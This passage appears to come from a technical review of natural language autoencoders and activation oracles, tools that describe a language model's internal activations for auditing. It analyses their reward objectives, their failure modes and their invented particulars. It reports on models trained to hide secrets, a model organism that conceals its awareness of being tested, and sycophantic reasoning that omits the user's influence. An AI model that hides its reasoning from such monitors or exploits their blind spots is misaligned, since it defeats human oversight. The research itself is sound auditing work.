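Limiting the description's length blocks another shortcut, which is to copy out the whole source text. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers, so given the full text it could recompute something very close to the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep descriptions under 500 tokens and train on activations from longer contexts, so the whole text doesn't fit. Bazzani and Mossing allow 150 tokens of description for contexts of up to 300. Neither limit prevents partial copying, and descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the source word for word.

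### Chalnev's independent version

Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method and published it in March 2026, two months before Anthropic. His describer takes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. He first trained it on about 50,000 examples, a mix of LatentQA questions and prediction of nearby tokens, instead of model-written summaries. He then trained it with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps, using four descriptions per activation and the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors as the reward.

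Cosine similarity and squared error are interchangeable here. For two vectors of length 1,

‖v − R(d)‖² = 2 − 2 cos(v, R(d))

so both rank a group of descriptions in the same order. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the constant and the factor of 2. The advantages, and therefore the updates, are identical.

Chalnev also tested whether the descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. He took 1,000 activations, had the describer write a description of each, rebuilt a vector from each description and looked for the closest of the 1,000 originals. The correct original was the closest 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. If the describer ignored its input, the closest would be the correct one once in a thousand attempts.

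Picking one of 1,000 equally likely activations takes about 10 bits of information. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, implies that Chalnev's descriptions carried at least 9.3 bits. This is strong evidence that the describer reads its input but, as Chalnev cautions, much weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate. If the pool covers many unrelated texts, a rough topic and the last few words may be enough to identify the right activation.

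### Why ignoring the activation earns nothing

Suppose the describer stays fixed and the reconstructor becomes as good as it can be. For each description d, the output with the lowest squared error is then the mean of all the activations that lead to d, written v̄_d. Substituting this into the formula for FVE gives

best possible FVE = (average of ‖v̄_d − v̄‖²) / (average of ‖v − v̄‖²)

The numerator measures how far apart the means for different descriptions lie. If the description doesn't vary with the activation, every v̄_d equals v̄, and the FVE is 0. Always answering "Python" therefore scores 0 here, although the judge in the previous section gave it 0.68 out of 1.

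The reward for reading is also much larger than under cross-entropy. In the earlier worked example, the topic and the detail together made up only 9 of 89 bits. Suppose the topic there accounts for 40% of the variance between activations and the detail for another 25%. A describer then gets an FVE of 0 if it reads nothing, 0.40 if it reads only the topic, and 0.65 if it reads both. It chooses its own wording, so it isn't penalized for failing to predict someone else's.

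A description that varies for the wrong reasons scores worse than no description. With an ideal reconstructor, a description of another, randomly chosen text scores on average as far below 0 as the matching description scores above it. *TinyNLA*, a hobby project that rebuilt the method for GPT-2 on a laptop, provides a small-scale example of a mismatched description scoring worse than none. On 500 new activations, the matching description scored +0.005, the best guess without a description scored −0.184, and a description of another text scored −0.321.

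The best blind guess, made without any information about the activation, has an FVE below 0 because *TinyNLA* forces every rebuilt vector to a fixed length. The mean of many vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, so the reconstructor can't output it. If all activations have length 1 and their mean has length m, the best blind guess has an FVE of −(1 − m)/(1 + m). The matching descriptions therefore did carry information, even though their score of 0.005 makes it look as if they carried none.

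### The link to mutual information

Barber and Agakov showed in 2003 that anyone who trains a model to predict a signal from a message obtains a lower bound on how much information the message carries. For activations V and descriptions D,

I(V; D) ≥ h(V) + average of log p̂(v | d)

where h(V) is the entropy of the activations and p̂ is any model that assigns probabilities to activations given a description. A poor model can only overestimate how much uncertainty the description leaves, so the right-hand side never exceeds the true value. The gap is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of activations for each description and the one that p̂ assigns.

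Lek and colleagues show that the reconstruction reward is a special case. For vectors of length 1, the negative squared error is, up to scale and a constant, the log-likelihood under a distribution centred on the direction of R(d). The entropy h(V) depends on neither the describer nor the reconstructor, so a higher average reward raises the guaranteed minimum of the information in the descriptions. When a describer is trained on reference descriptions, reading the activations can lower its loss by at most the information the references share with them. A describer trained on reconstruction writes its own descriptions, so it can increase the information they share with the activations.

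The guarantee can be far too low, and some information adds nothing to the reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point east, west, north and south. A description that narrows these to "east or west" conveys one bit. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the lowest possible error is the same with or without the description. They propose a reward based on removing noise from the activation, which does reward such a description.

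### How training can get stuck

The describer is rewarded for reading the activation only if the reconstructor uses its descriptions. If the describer ignores the activation, its descriptions contain no information about it, and the reconstructor does best by outputting the mean activation whatever the text. Every description in a group then has the same error and gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the describer doesn't change. The reconstructor doesn't change either, because the text it receives is still uninformative.

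The formula for the describer's update gives the same result. The expected gradient is the average of r · ∇ log q(d | v) over sampled descriptions. If r is the same for every description, it factors out of the average, leaving r times the gradient of the total probability of all descriptions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

Small departures from this point barely raise the reward. If the descriptions depend on the activation to a small degree ε, the means v̄_d move apart by an amount proportional to ε, and the FVE rises only in proportion to ε². Random variation could eventually start the model learning to read the activation, but the signal is extremely weak at first. Cross-entropy training does not have this problem because the references already differ from one activation to the next, which gives the model a small incentive to read from the first step.

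The warm start puts both models well away from the stuck point, because the describer's text already varies with the activation and the reconstructor can already use that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tune the strength of the injected vector so that the describer makes use of it. They train describers on correct summaries and on randomly reassigned ones, then choose the strength that gives the largest gap in final loss between the two. The activation is useless for predicting a reassigned summary, so the gap estimates how much the activation helps the describer.

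The KL penalty can help or hurt, depending on the reference model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the warm-started describer, which receives the activation too, so a describer that begins to ignore its input pays a penalty. Chalnev used the original language model and gave it only the text of the description, without the activation. Averaged over activations, that penalty equals

I(V; D) + KL( q̄ ‖ p₀ )

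where q̄ is the overall distribution of descriptions and p₀ is the original model's distribution. The describer therefore pays for every bit it conveys about the activation, much as in the variational autoencoders that learn to ignore their vectors. Chalnev's retrieval result shows that the reward outweighed the penalty in his run.

There is less evidence that real training runs get stuck like this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, so the text was clearly carrying some information about the activations. A likely explanation is that a reconstructor without a warm start gives different vectors for different strings instead of always outputting the mean. Some of those vectors happen to lie closer to a given activation, and the describer can learn to choose the strings that produce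 them. The documented benefit of the warm start is therefore that it keeps the text readable. The argument that it also prevents a complete collapse is sound in theory, but these experiments did not test it.

In practice, the problem seems more likely to be partial. Suppose a describer reads the topic correctly but picks names at random. The reconstructor then does best by ignoring the names, and once it does, a correct name gets no more reward than an invented one. The FVE can keep rising as the describer gets better at reading topics, even if it still picks names at random.

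### What the reward leaves out

The loss compares two vectors and has no term for the source text, what the description means or how the target model uses the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

The imaginary describer that always swaps "Ruby" and "Python" would earn the same reward as a correct one, because a reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the swapped meanings. The same is true of any consistent substitution of one text for another. Only the KL penalty and both models' existing knowledge of English favour the ordinary meanings, and neither rules out false text that still helps the reconstructor. Readability is no better protected, and the Claude autoencoders' writing got steadily worse during training.

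The reward also weights information by how much of the variance it explains, which may have little to do with its importance to an auditor. If a suspicion of being tested accounts for 1% of the variance, an autoencoder could miss it completely and still reach an FVE of 0.99.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this mismatch when they tracked several tests over training. In one, Qwen3-8B answered mathematics problems without written working, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible method of solution. Another tested whether descriptions revealed the period in which a prose excerpt was written. Scores on both rose sharply in the first 100 steps and then declined, although the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation may have displaced the details these tests measure. For most of the run, however,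 the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and artificially injected concepts.

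## Answers that stay the same whatever the activation

Both training objectives reward a describer to some extent for using its input, but trained describers still produce answers that do not depend on it. A describer may have a stock answer, such as the same number for every arithmetic problem. It may give a generic answer that suits almost any input, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Its answer may also depend only on the wording of the question, so that rephrasing the question changes the answer but swapping the activation does not.

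Stock answers and answers determined by the question's wording don't depend on the activation, so both satisfy P(c | v, q) = P(c | q) for every activation v. The only way to tell them apart is to change the question. Generic answers are harder to classify. The describer may have read something from the activation before writing one, but nobody can tell from the answer, because it would be just as true of another activation.

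Most of the evidence comes from *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), which tested the Qwen3 oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released. Karvonen's team mostly audited models fine-tuned to hide something. Jakkli's team wanted more realistic settings, so they mainly used an ordinary Qwen3-32B as the target and took activations from the middle of its 64 layers.

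### One number for every problem

Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model arithmetic problems and made it answer immediately, without writing out any steps. They took its activations before it output any digits, either from the whole prompt or only from the markers that open the assistant's turn. They then asked the oracle about the number the model was about to give.

The researchers published the oracle's answers for four problems, whose correct results were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle answered "the number 10" every time. When asked whether the model was planning an answer, it gave 12 for two of the problems and 123456789 for a third. The number therefore varied more with the question than with the problem. The researchers said the oracle repeated itself even for 1+1.

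The four published problems are long nested expressions, and Qwen3-32B may not have been able to compute the results without writing out the steps. That would not explain the oracle's failure on 1+1. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number may have ranked just below the oracle's top answer, but they did not test this rigorously. Bauer and colleagues also describe the original oracle as repeating the same few numbers.

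Chalnev ran a simpler version on his own describer, which writes free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. He gave Qwen3-8B 50 arithmetic problems at each level of difficulty, written as expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", and took the middle-layer activation at the final space.

| Length of the answer | Description contains the answer | Description contains its first digit |
|---|---|---|
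| One digit | 46% | 52% |
| Two digits | 0% | 52% |
| Three digits | 0% | 24% |

The describer mostly named numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. A fixed list could do about as well as its 52% for two-digit answers, so that score may not indicate partial success. If the problems came from the times table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, a description that always listed 5, 10, 12 and 15 would contain the right first digit for 59% of the 58 two-digit products. If only the leading digit of each listed number counted, it would be right for 36%. The result for one-digit answers is too high for such a list, so the describer probably read something there. It may have read only a number in the problem, since most one-digit products have 1 as a factor and therefore equal the other factor.

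To check whether the model had computed the answer by the middle layer, Chalnev trained a linear probe on activations from the same position. The probe identified the first digit of two-digit answers 100% of the time, so the information was in the vector the describer received, but the describer did not read it. Scoring the probe on new problems would make this conclusion firmer, but Chalnev does not report whether he did so. The test on Qwen3-32B had no such probe, so it couldn't show whether the describer missed the answer or the activation lacked it.

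The same describer did very well in Chalnev's retrieval test, so it reads enough about topics and nearby words to tell activations apart, but it gives stock numbers for arithmetic. Its reconstructor may have learned to ignore numbers, in which case the describer would get no reward for naming the right one.

### Always "No"

Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles frequently answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. Oracle training doesn't obviously explain this, because Karvonen and colleagues had kept "Yes" and "No" roughly equally common in each classification task.

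An oracle that always answers "No" may still be reading. Let s be the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No", and split it into two parts:

s = b(q) + r(v, q)

Here b is a bias from the question and r is the activation's contribution. The oracle answers "Yes" only when s is above zero. If b is −5 and r ranges from −2 to 2, every written answer is "No", although s still changes with the activation.

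The AUC is a common measure that the bias b does not affect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Both cases get the same question, so b cancels out of the comparison. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The distinction affects how to interpret the test for sycophancy, which here means giving the answer the user seems to want. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 prompts from Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. Qwen3-32B reliably chose answer A on these prompts, but switched to B when the prompt hinted that the user preferred B. It then defended B in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. The researchers tested the oracle on ten prompts with the hint and ten without, asking questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

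The oracle showed little signal at most positions. Its AUC was 0.60 with activations from the model's whole response, although the researchers' summary gives about 0.55. It also reached only 0.55 when predicting, from the tokens just before the response, whether the model would choose A or B. A probe trained on the same activations to detect sycophancy reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its own training data and warn that it may have memorised the examples. Unlike Chalnev's probe result, this one is therefore poor evidence that the oracle missed information it could have read.

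Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on a sycophancy task built from the same dataset and got a very different result. Its accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83. They conclude that the earlier near-chance result was largely due to poor calibration, specifically the oracle's bias towards "No".

Their explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the earlier result was already an AUC. It would fit if Jakkli and colleagues had computed that AUC from the written answers instead of the underlying scores. An AUC computed that way is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so an oracle that always answers "No" gets exactly 0.5. The sample was also very small, with ten cases of each kind. At that size, the AUC of a pure guesser has a standard error of about 0.13, so a score of 0.60 could easily come from guessing or from a considerably better oracle. Sycophancy is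 therefore the weakest of these tests as evidence that the oracle ignores its input. Still, an auditor who sees only the written answers would learn nothing from an oracle that always writes "No".

### When the wording settles the answer

Bauer and colleagues report that replacing "Is this sycophantic?" with "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can easily change an oracle's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The activations are the same, but the new wording shifts b, and answers close to the threshold flip. The AUC stayed relatively stable across such changes.

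The order of the options can have a similar effect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt. They then took activations from before the sign appeared and asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. To allow for the effect of order, they compared the scores of the two words with the options in both orders.

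Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 ways to ask the oracle a question and score its answer. The best had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. The original model, without the oracle's training, scored 0.362 with the same method, but 0.580 with the method that worked best for it. The researchers conclude that the oracle added at most a little information.

On one benchmark, the original model's AUC was 0.196, compared with 0.716 for the oracle. A score that far below 0.5 means the model separated the cases well but in the wrong direction, and reversing its answers would give 0.804. On another benchmark, reversal would raise the original model's AUC from 0.294 to 0.706, almost the same as the oracle's 0.702. On these two benchmarks, oracle training may have mainly corrected the direction of the answers. That correction is useful because an auditor without labels would not know to reverse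 them, but it isn't evidence that the oracle learned to read more from the vector. The best of ten probes also did poorly, with a median AUC of 0.661, so the oracle's weak score may partly reflect a signal that is hard to find.

### Answers that fit any input

Jakkli and colleagues measured vagueness by questioning the oracle at 77 points in 33 solutions to problems from geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic.

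In one logic puzzle, the target model had to work out which of three people were lying, and had begun to suspect that it had missed a constraint. The oracle answered that the model was missing "the specific values of the variables that satisfy all the equations simultaneously". The puzzle had no equations, though the answer would fit many mathematics problems. The oracle also reported uncertainty about whether the deductions fitted the given conditions, which is true of nearly anyone stuck on a logic puzzle. Other answers were specific but wrong, such as mentions of fish and hens for a problem about ice cubes.

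The 49.4% reflects a judgement of how the answers read, not a count of how many ignored the activation. The oracle may have answered "the model is uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation" because it correctly read from the activation that the text involves calculation. But most of the problems involved mathematics or logic, so it could also have inferred this from the questions and its own habits. Bauer and colleagues recommend checking a model judge's verdicts on vagueness by hand.

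Counting identical outputs requires no judge. Zhao and colleagues report the share of reconstructed texts that exactly match the text produced for another input. This share never exceeded 0.4% for their own describers, which rules out a fixed text but not a stock claim reworded slightly each time. They did not compute the share for the question-answering oracles in their comparison, which produced no reconstructions.

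### The same words in a different state

An answer can also vary from case to case and still miss what the question is about. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this with 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked information the model needed. In one pair, the first prompt gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area.

The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's solutions, such as "That means we only need to", from which a reader can't tell whether the prompt was complete. They gave the oracle the activations over such short passages and asked whether the model was missing information. In the third condition below, the model worked on the incomplete prompt, but the researchers inserted the exact words from the complete version at the point where the oracle read.

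| Prompt | Words at the point of reading | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third conditions have the same words at the point of reading but different preceding text, so the model should be in a different state. The oracle gave the same classification in both conditions in 53 of 54 cases. A fixed answer can't explain this, because the oracle reported missing information in only slightly more than half the cases. Unrelated answers would have agreed about half the time. The agreement suggests that the oracle's answer depended on those words. The 78% in the second condition fits this explanation, since the model's own words could reveal its confusion in that condition.

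The reasons the oracle gave were no better. Its reports of missing information were all wrong when the prompt was complete, and it named the missing item in at most one of 54 cases when the prompt was incomplete.

Jakkli and colleagues conclude only that the oracle may rely largely on surface cues. Without a probe, nobody knows whether the activations over a neutral phrase contain usable information about the model's confusion. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own benchmark, warn that it may be impossible for an oracle to extract this information.

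### Where the same oracles do read

The strongest evidence that answers do depend on the activation comes from steering, or adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept "pirate" at strengths from 0 to 1 while the model chatted about its day. At a strength of 0.15, the text was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read it detected no change. But the oracle described the model as eager to explore new places and "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean".

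A guess from the visible text would hardly have mentioned the sea, so the oracle must have read it from the activations. By a strength of 0.5, the model greeted the user with "Ahoy, matey!" At 1, it produced only a string of fours, and the oracle gave empty answers. The test covered only one concept, and Karvonen and colleagues list acting like a pirate among the example personas in the oracle's training data.

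The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens in the model's reasoning better than a language model that saw the same passage as text. Its F1 score for next tokens was about 38%, against 30% for the language model. For previous tokens, the scores were 45% and 20%. Most of the oracle's training examples were for this kind of task.

Tests on backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning, gave mixed results. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B backtracked and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, the model had just reached −4006 and was about to recheck its last step. The oracle received activations from only a few tokens around each point, and about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

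The oracle chose the correct reason from four options 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the words at the same position, such as "Wait", scored 47%. The comparison used 15 questions, so the oracle got about ten right and the language model about seven. A difference of three questions is too small to establish an advantage. The language model also scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some options must have been easy to rule out without the activation.

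Editing the reasoning gave clearer evidence of what the oracle had read. In 15 cases, the researchers changed the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but left the words at the point of reading unchanged. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, stayed the same in five and changed to something wrong in two. In one of the eight, the researchers replaced a check of 17 × 23 by an algebraic identity with a check of its last digit, and the oracle's answer shifted from algebra to digits.

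The oracle read activations over the same words both times, so the new information must have come from the activations. But all eight correct answers repeated a word from just before the point where the oracle read the activations. The oracle was recovering nearby text from them, which isn't evidence that it had identified the model's reason for backtracking.

### Why the setting matters

Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the answer. Suppose an activation multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 50. On an open question about a number, the oracle might start with a probability of 30% for "10" and 0.1% for the correct number. The activation raises the probability of the correct number to about 5%, so the oracle still outputs "10". If the oracle instead starts with four equally likely options, the same activation raises the probability of the correct one from 25% to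 94%.

The oracle has read as much from the activation in both cases, but only the second answer shows it. This would explain why Torrielli and colleagues got better results when oracles scored a list of candidate words. Jakkli and colleagues also left this possibility open in the arithmetic test. It can't explain the result of the missing-information test, where a simple classification hardly changed.

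Similarity to the training tasks is another likely reason. A pirate vector and a neighbouring word both resemble something the oracle had learned to look for. Predicting the result of a calculation also resembles next-token prediction. But the training passages came from web pages and chats, where the next token is rarely the answer to a sum, and the researchers worded their question differently from those in training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of these tests, also says that the successful tasks were closer to the training data and that the failures can probably be fixed.

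Steering also produces an unusually clear signal, because it adds the same direction throughout the text. Jakkli and colleagues point to research suggesting that fine-tuning a model to have a hidden trait may similarly add a constant shift to its activations. If so, the secret-keeping models on which the oracles first did well were easier to read than an ordinary model working through a problem. Karvonen and colleagues had anticipated this concern, and for two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model they made 90% of the fine-tuning data ordinary chat so that such traces would be less obvious.

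Information about why a model backtracks, by contrast, may be spread over many positions. Bauer and colleagues varied how many activations the original oracle received when it explained why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Its average score out of 5 was 1.26 with only the last token, 1.54 with five tokens, 1.94 with twenty and 2.10 with fifty. It roughly matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text at twenty tokens and did better at fifty. Jakkli's team had supplied only a handful of tokens in their backtracking test, so some of the oracle's failures there may have come from receiving too few activations.

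## Right topic, wrong particulars, and drift to other topics

A describer can get the topic of a text right and most of the particulars wrong. Chalnev tried his describer on a word problem in which Alice gives some apples to Bob. From the activation at the word "She", it described Sarah giving away marbles. The kind of event was right, a girl or woman handing counted objects to someone, but the person and the objects were wrong. The description from a full stop elsewhere in the problem did mention apples, but it used "he" instead of "she" and gave their number as 5, 6 or 10.

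The describer apparently read from the activation that someone was giving things away in a word problem, then added a name and an object that are common in such problems. It would be unlikely to mention Sarah for an activation from a football report, so her name is not a stock answer like the number 10 in the arithmetic tests.

### Particulars that fit the topic

Jakkli and colleagues give two similar examples in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. In one, the target model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, some of them identical. When the researchers asked which alternatives the model was considering, the oracle mentioned arranging the letters in "BANANA". This standard textbook exercise has nearly the same formula, since both problems divide a factorial by the factorials of the numbers of identical items. BANANA has three As and two Ns. The oracle seems to have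 identified the type of problem and then given its best-known example.

The other problem was about someone adding ice cubes to a frying pan every minute. For a single point in the model's reasoning, the oracle answered that the model was missing the number of fish caught on the first day, that it was uncertain how many fish were in the pond, and that it was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. These answers match the original only in describing a word problem about counting things, perhaps over several periods of time.

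On the clinical summaries that Zhao and colleagues used, the answers got worse as the questions got more specific. Their three question-answering describers almost always gave the patient's sex correctly, while a model that answered without any information was right 70% of the time. They gave the patient's age to within two years in 32% to 39% of cases, compared with 20% without information. On the key medical finding, they scored at most 0.04 out of 1.

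One summary was about a Ms. Montgomery, aged 44, with irregular periods and hot flashes. All three describers gave her age as 45. For the key finding they named a hormone drug, birth control pills and hormone replacement therapy, which such a patient might well take but the summary doesn't mention. Two of them called her Ms. Smith. The third called her "NAME_1", the placeholder for removed names in LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the datasets in the training corpus. Another summary was about a Mr. Smith, but none of the three describers used that name for him.

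Some particulars may be missing from the activation, but Chalnev's comparison with probes suggests that descriptions also fail to convey particulars that the activation contains. A judge that saw only his describer's text could tell sports news from other news in 91.5% of cases, close to the 94.2% of a probe on the same activations. But the judge correctly identified the gender of the person in a short biography in only 61.3% of cases, compared with 81.0% for the probe.

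### From a topic to a name

Let t(v) be the theme that the describer reads from activation v. If it reads nothing else, the probability of a particular claim c depends only on the theme:

P(c | v) = P(c | t(v))

Two texts with the same theme then get the same probabilities for every name, number and quotation, whatever each text contains.

Suppose the describer has read that a girl in a word problem is giving something away. Suppose also that 40% of such problems call her Sarah, 30% Emma, 20% Alice and 10% Maria, and that the describer has learned these frequencies exactly. If it samples a name in proportion to its probability, the chance that the name is right is

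0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

If the describer always takes the most likely name, it outputs "Sarah" and is right 40% of the time. In both cases the reader sees a sentence such as "Sarah gives the marbles away", which sounds equally sure whether the name came from the activation or from the frequencies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample in proportion to probability, so the lower figure, 30%, applies to their describers. If a description contains three independent particulars with these odds, all three are right in 2.7% of samples, or 6.4% if the describer always takes the most likely option.

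The warm start discourages the describer from writing only "a girl", as a cautious describer would. The prompt for the reference summaries told Claude Opus 4.5 to be "specific and precise" and invited it to include examples from the text. Opus could quote accurately because it had the text, but the describer learns to write in the same style from one vector.

This probably explains many of the invented quotations. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions from their standard NLA shared a run of only 2.8 tokens with the source on average, about two words. The average rose to 11.2 tokens when they gave the describer activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. The describer could evidently reproduce recent wording when it had an activation for each token. When it has only one activation, the phrases it puts in quotation marks are usually guesses at what that kind of text might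 contain.

Invented particulars can also pass a simple test for reading. If a researcher replaces the activation with one from a football report, Sarah disappears from the description, so her name depended on the activation, though only through the theme. To find out whether the describer had read the name, the researcher would have to use an activation from another word problem about a girl with a different name. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that one NLA did little better than chance in a comparison with rival descriptions that differed in a single claim.

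### How one wrong word can change the subject

Once the describer has written "Sarah", the name can influence everything that follows, because the probability of a whole description w₁ … wₙ is a product in which each token depends on the earlier ones:

P(w₁ … wₙ | v) = P(w₁ | v) · P(w₂ | v, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | v, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The activation stays the same while the text grows, and fluent text strongly constrains what can follow. Suppose the activation from the plate problem makes words about plates three times as likely as words about letters. After "the different arrangements of the letters in the word", the wording alone might make "BANANA" 1,000 times as likely as "plates". With both effects combined, "BANANA" is still more than 300 times as likely.

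This is one way a description can drift from the subject of the input to one that is common or easy to continue. The later sentences can be consistent with each other but have little to do with the input. The describer can still return to the original topic, because it can use the activation again at every token.

An example from Lek and colleagues shows that early words in a description don't always determine later ones. The source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was also about somebody's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. If the first name had determined the rest, the describer would have repeated it. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" also slightly resemble "Grizzell", so the describer may have read part of the spelling and filled in the rest.

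A finished answer often doesn't show where it went wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave their describers the activation from a request for a podcast script about why women are inferior to men, and asked what the user wanted help with. One described a podcast script but not its subject. The LatentQA describer answered that the user wanted points on why women are better than men, which keeps the comparison but reverses it. The activation oracle answered that the user wanted points to discuss with their wife about getting a dog. The word "wife" may have led the oracle from the sexes to domestic life, or the oracle may have had the wrong topic from the first word.

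No published work appears to measure how often descriptions drift, or whether their later sentences are less accurate than their earlier ones. The closest results come from two posts that measured neither, but tested which parts of an NLA description matter for reconstructing the activation. *some observations about nla explanations* reports that removing the last paragraph harmed reconstruction far more than removing the first two. *nla thought anchors* instead found that the first sentence mattered most, both for reconstruction and for whether the target model's final answer appeared in the description. The second result would fit the idea that early wording steers the rest of the description.

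Comparing the accuracy of early and late sentences wouldn't settle the question for NLAs. The warm start trains them to write in a fixed order, with the last item covering the very end of the text, so a difference in accuracy could come from the kind of claim instead of its position. A more informative test would give the describer the same activation with two different openings, one with the right particular and one with a wrong one, and compare how often each continuation leaves the topic.

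### Themes, entities and details in the Opus 4.6 descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined how the accuracy of claims made by their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on how specific the claims are. They ran the NLA on text of the kind used in pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each description, sorted them by specificity and judged whether the text supported them.

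| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | about 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure called Jungjong | about 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | about 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. The description of one text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the dynasty's official annals, which the text could reasonably have cited but didn't mention. Haiku 4.5 sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between themes and everything else is too large for occasional mistakes to explain.

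Descriptions of smaller open models are worse. Lek and colleagues had a judge model check every claim from four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up 55% to 75% of the tokens. Yet when another judge saw only a description from one of these NLAs, it picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that, for an NLA trained on Qwen 3.6-27B, the text did not support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations; a typical error was "James" in place of "Mike". These studies used different texts and judges from Anthropic's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the descriptions show the same combination of a useful gist and false particulars.

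Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the describer has read. Broad claims are true of more texts, so they are easier to get right by chance. Denamganaï measures the informativeness of a claim as

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations for which the claim is true. With logarithms to base 2, a theme that fits half of all texts carries 1 bit, and a detail that fits one text in a thousand carries about 10. If the themes in the Opus descriptions were as broad as the first, an accuracy of 64% would be unimpressive. If the details were as rare as the second, getting 24% of them right would be strong evidence of reading. One would need the rate at which the same claims fit other texts to tell how close either case is to the truth.

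Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving individual claims less weight. Their percentages support this, although more than a third of the thematic claims were wrong too. The advice is also hard to follow, because the reader has to decide which theme a false detail reflects. A reader who already knows the plate problem can see what it shares with BANANA, but one who has only the oracle's answer would more naturally conclude that the activations were about spelling or word puzzles.

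### Whether repetition makes a claim more credible

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give a specific claim more weight when it appears in the descriptions of several tokens. To test this, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

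We should expect this because neighbouring activations carry much of the same information. A describer that reads a fact at one token will often read it at the next, while independent guesses should vary. In the word problem about Alice, Chalnev's describer mentioned apples at two positions and marbles at one, so counting mentions would have favoured apples, the right object. Themes probably also contribute to the pattern, since they are true more often than details and tend to stay the same from one token to the next.

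But guesses from a shared prior cluster on the likeliest answers. Suppose the describer reads the theme of the word problem at ten neighbouring tokens and draws the girl's name independently each time, with the frequencies given earlier. Whatever her real name is, Sarah appears in four of the ten descriptions on average, and in at least two with 95% probability. If the describer always picks the likeliest name, all ten descriptions use the name Sarah, and in 60% of cases all ten are wrong.

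The pattern Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found can arise even when the describer reads no names from the activations. In this example, a correct name in the last description appears in an average of 3.0 of the nine earlier descriptions, and an incorrect name in 2.6. Correct names recur more because the names the describer uses most often are also most often right. Their result therefore justifies giving recurring claims somewhat more credence, but it doesn't establish that the describer read them from the activations.

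The ice-cube problem is an extreme case. Two of the oracle's three answers mentioned fish and the third mentioned hens, so a reader looking for repeated themes would conclude that the problem was about animals. The advice to look for repeated themes was meant for NLAs, whose descriptions don't respond to a question, but NLAs also have priors.

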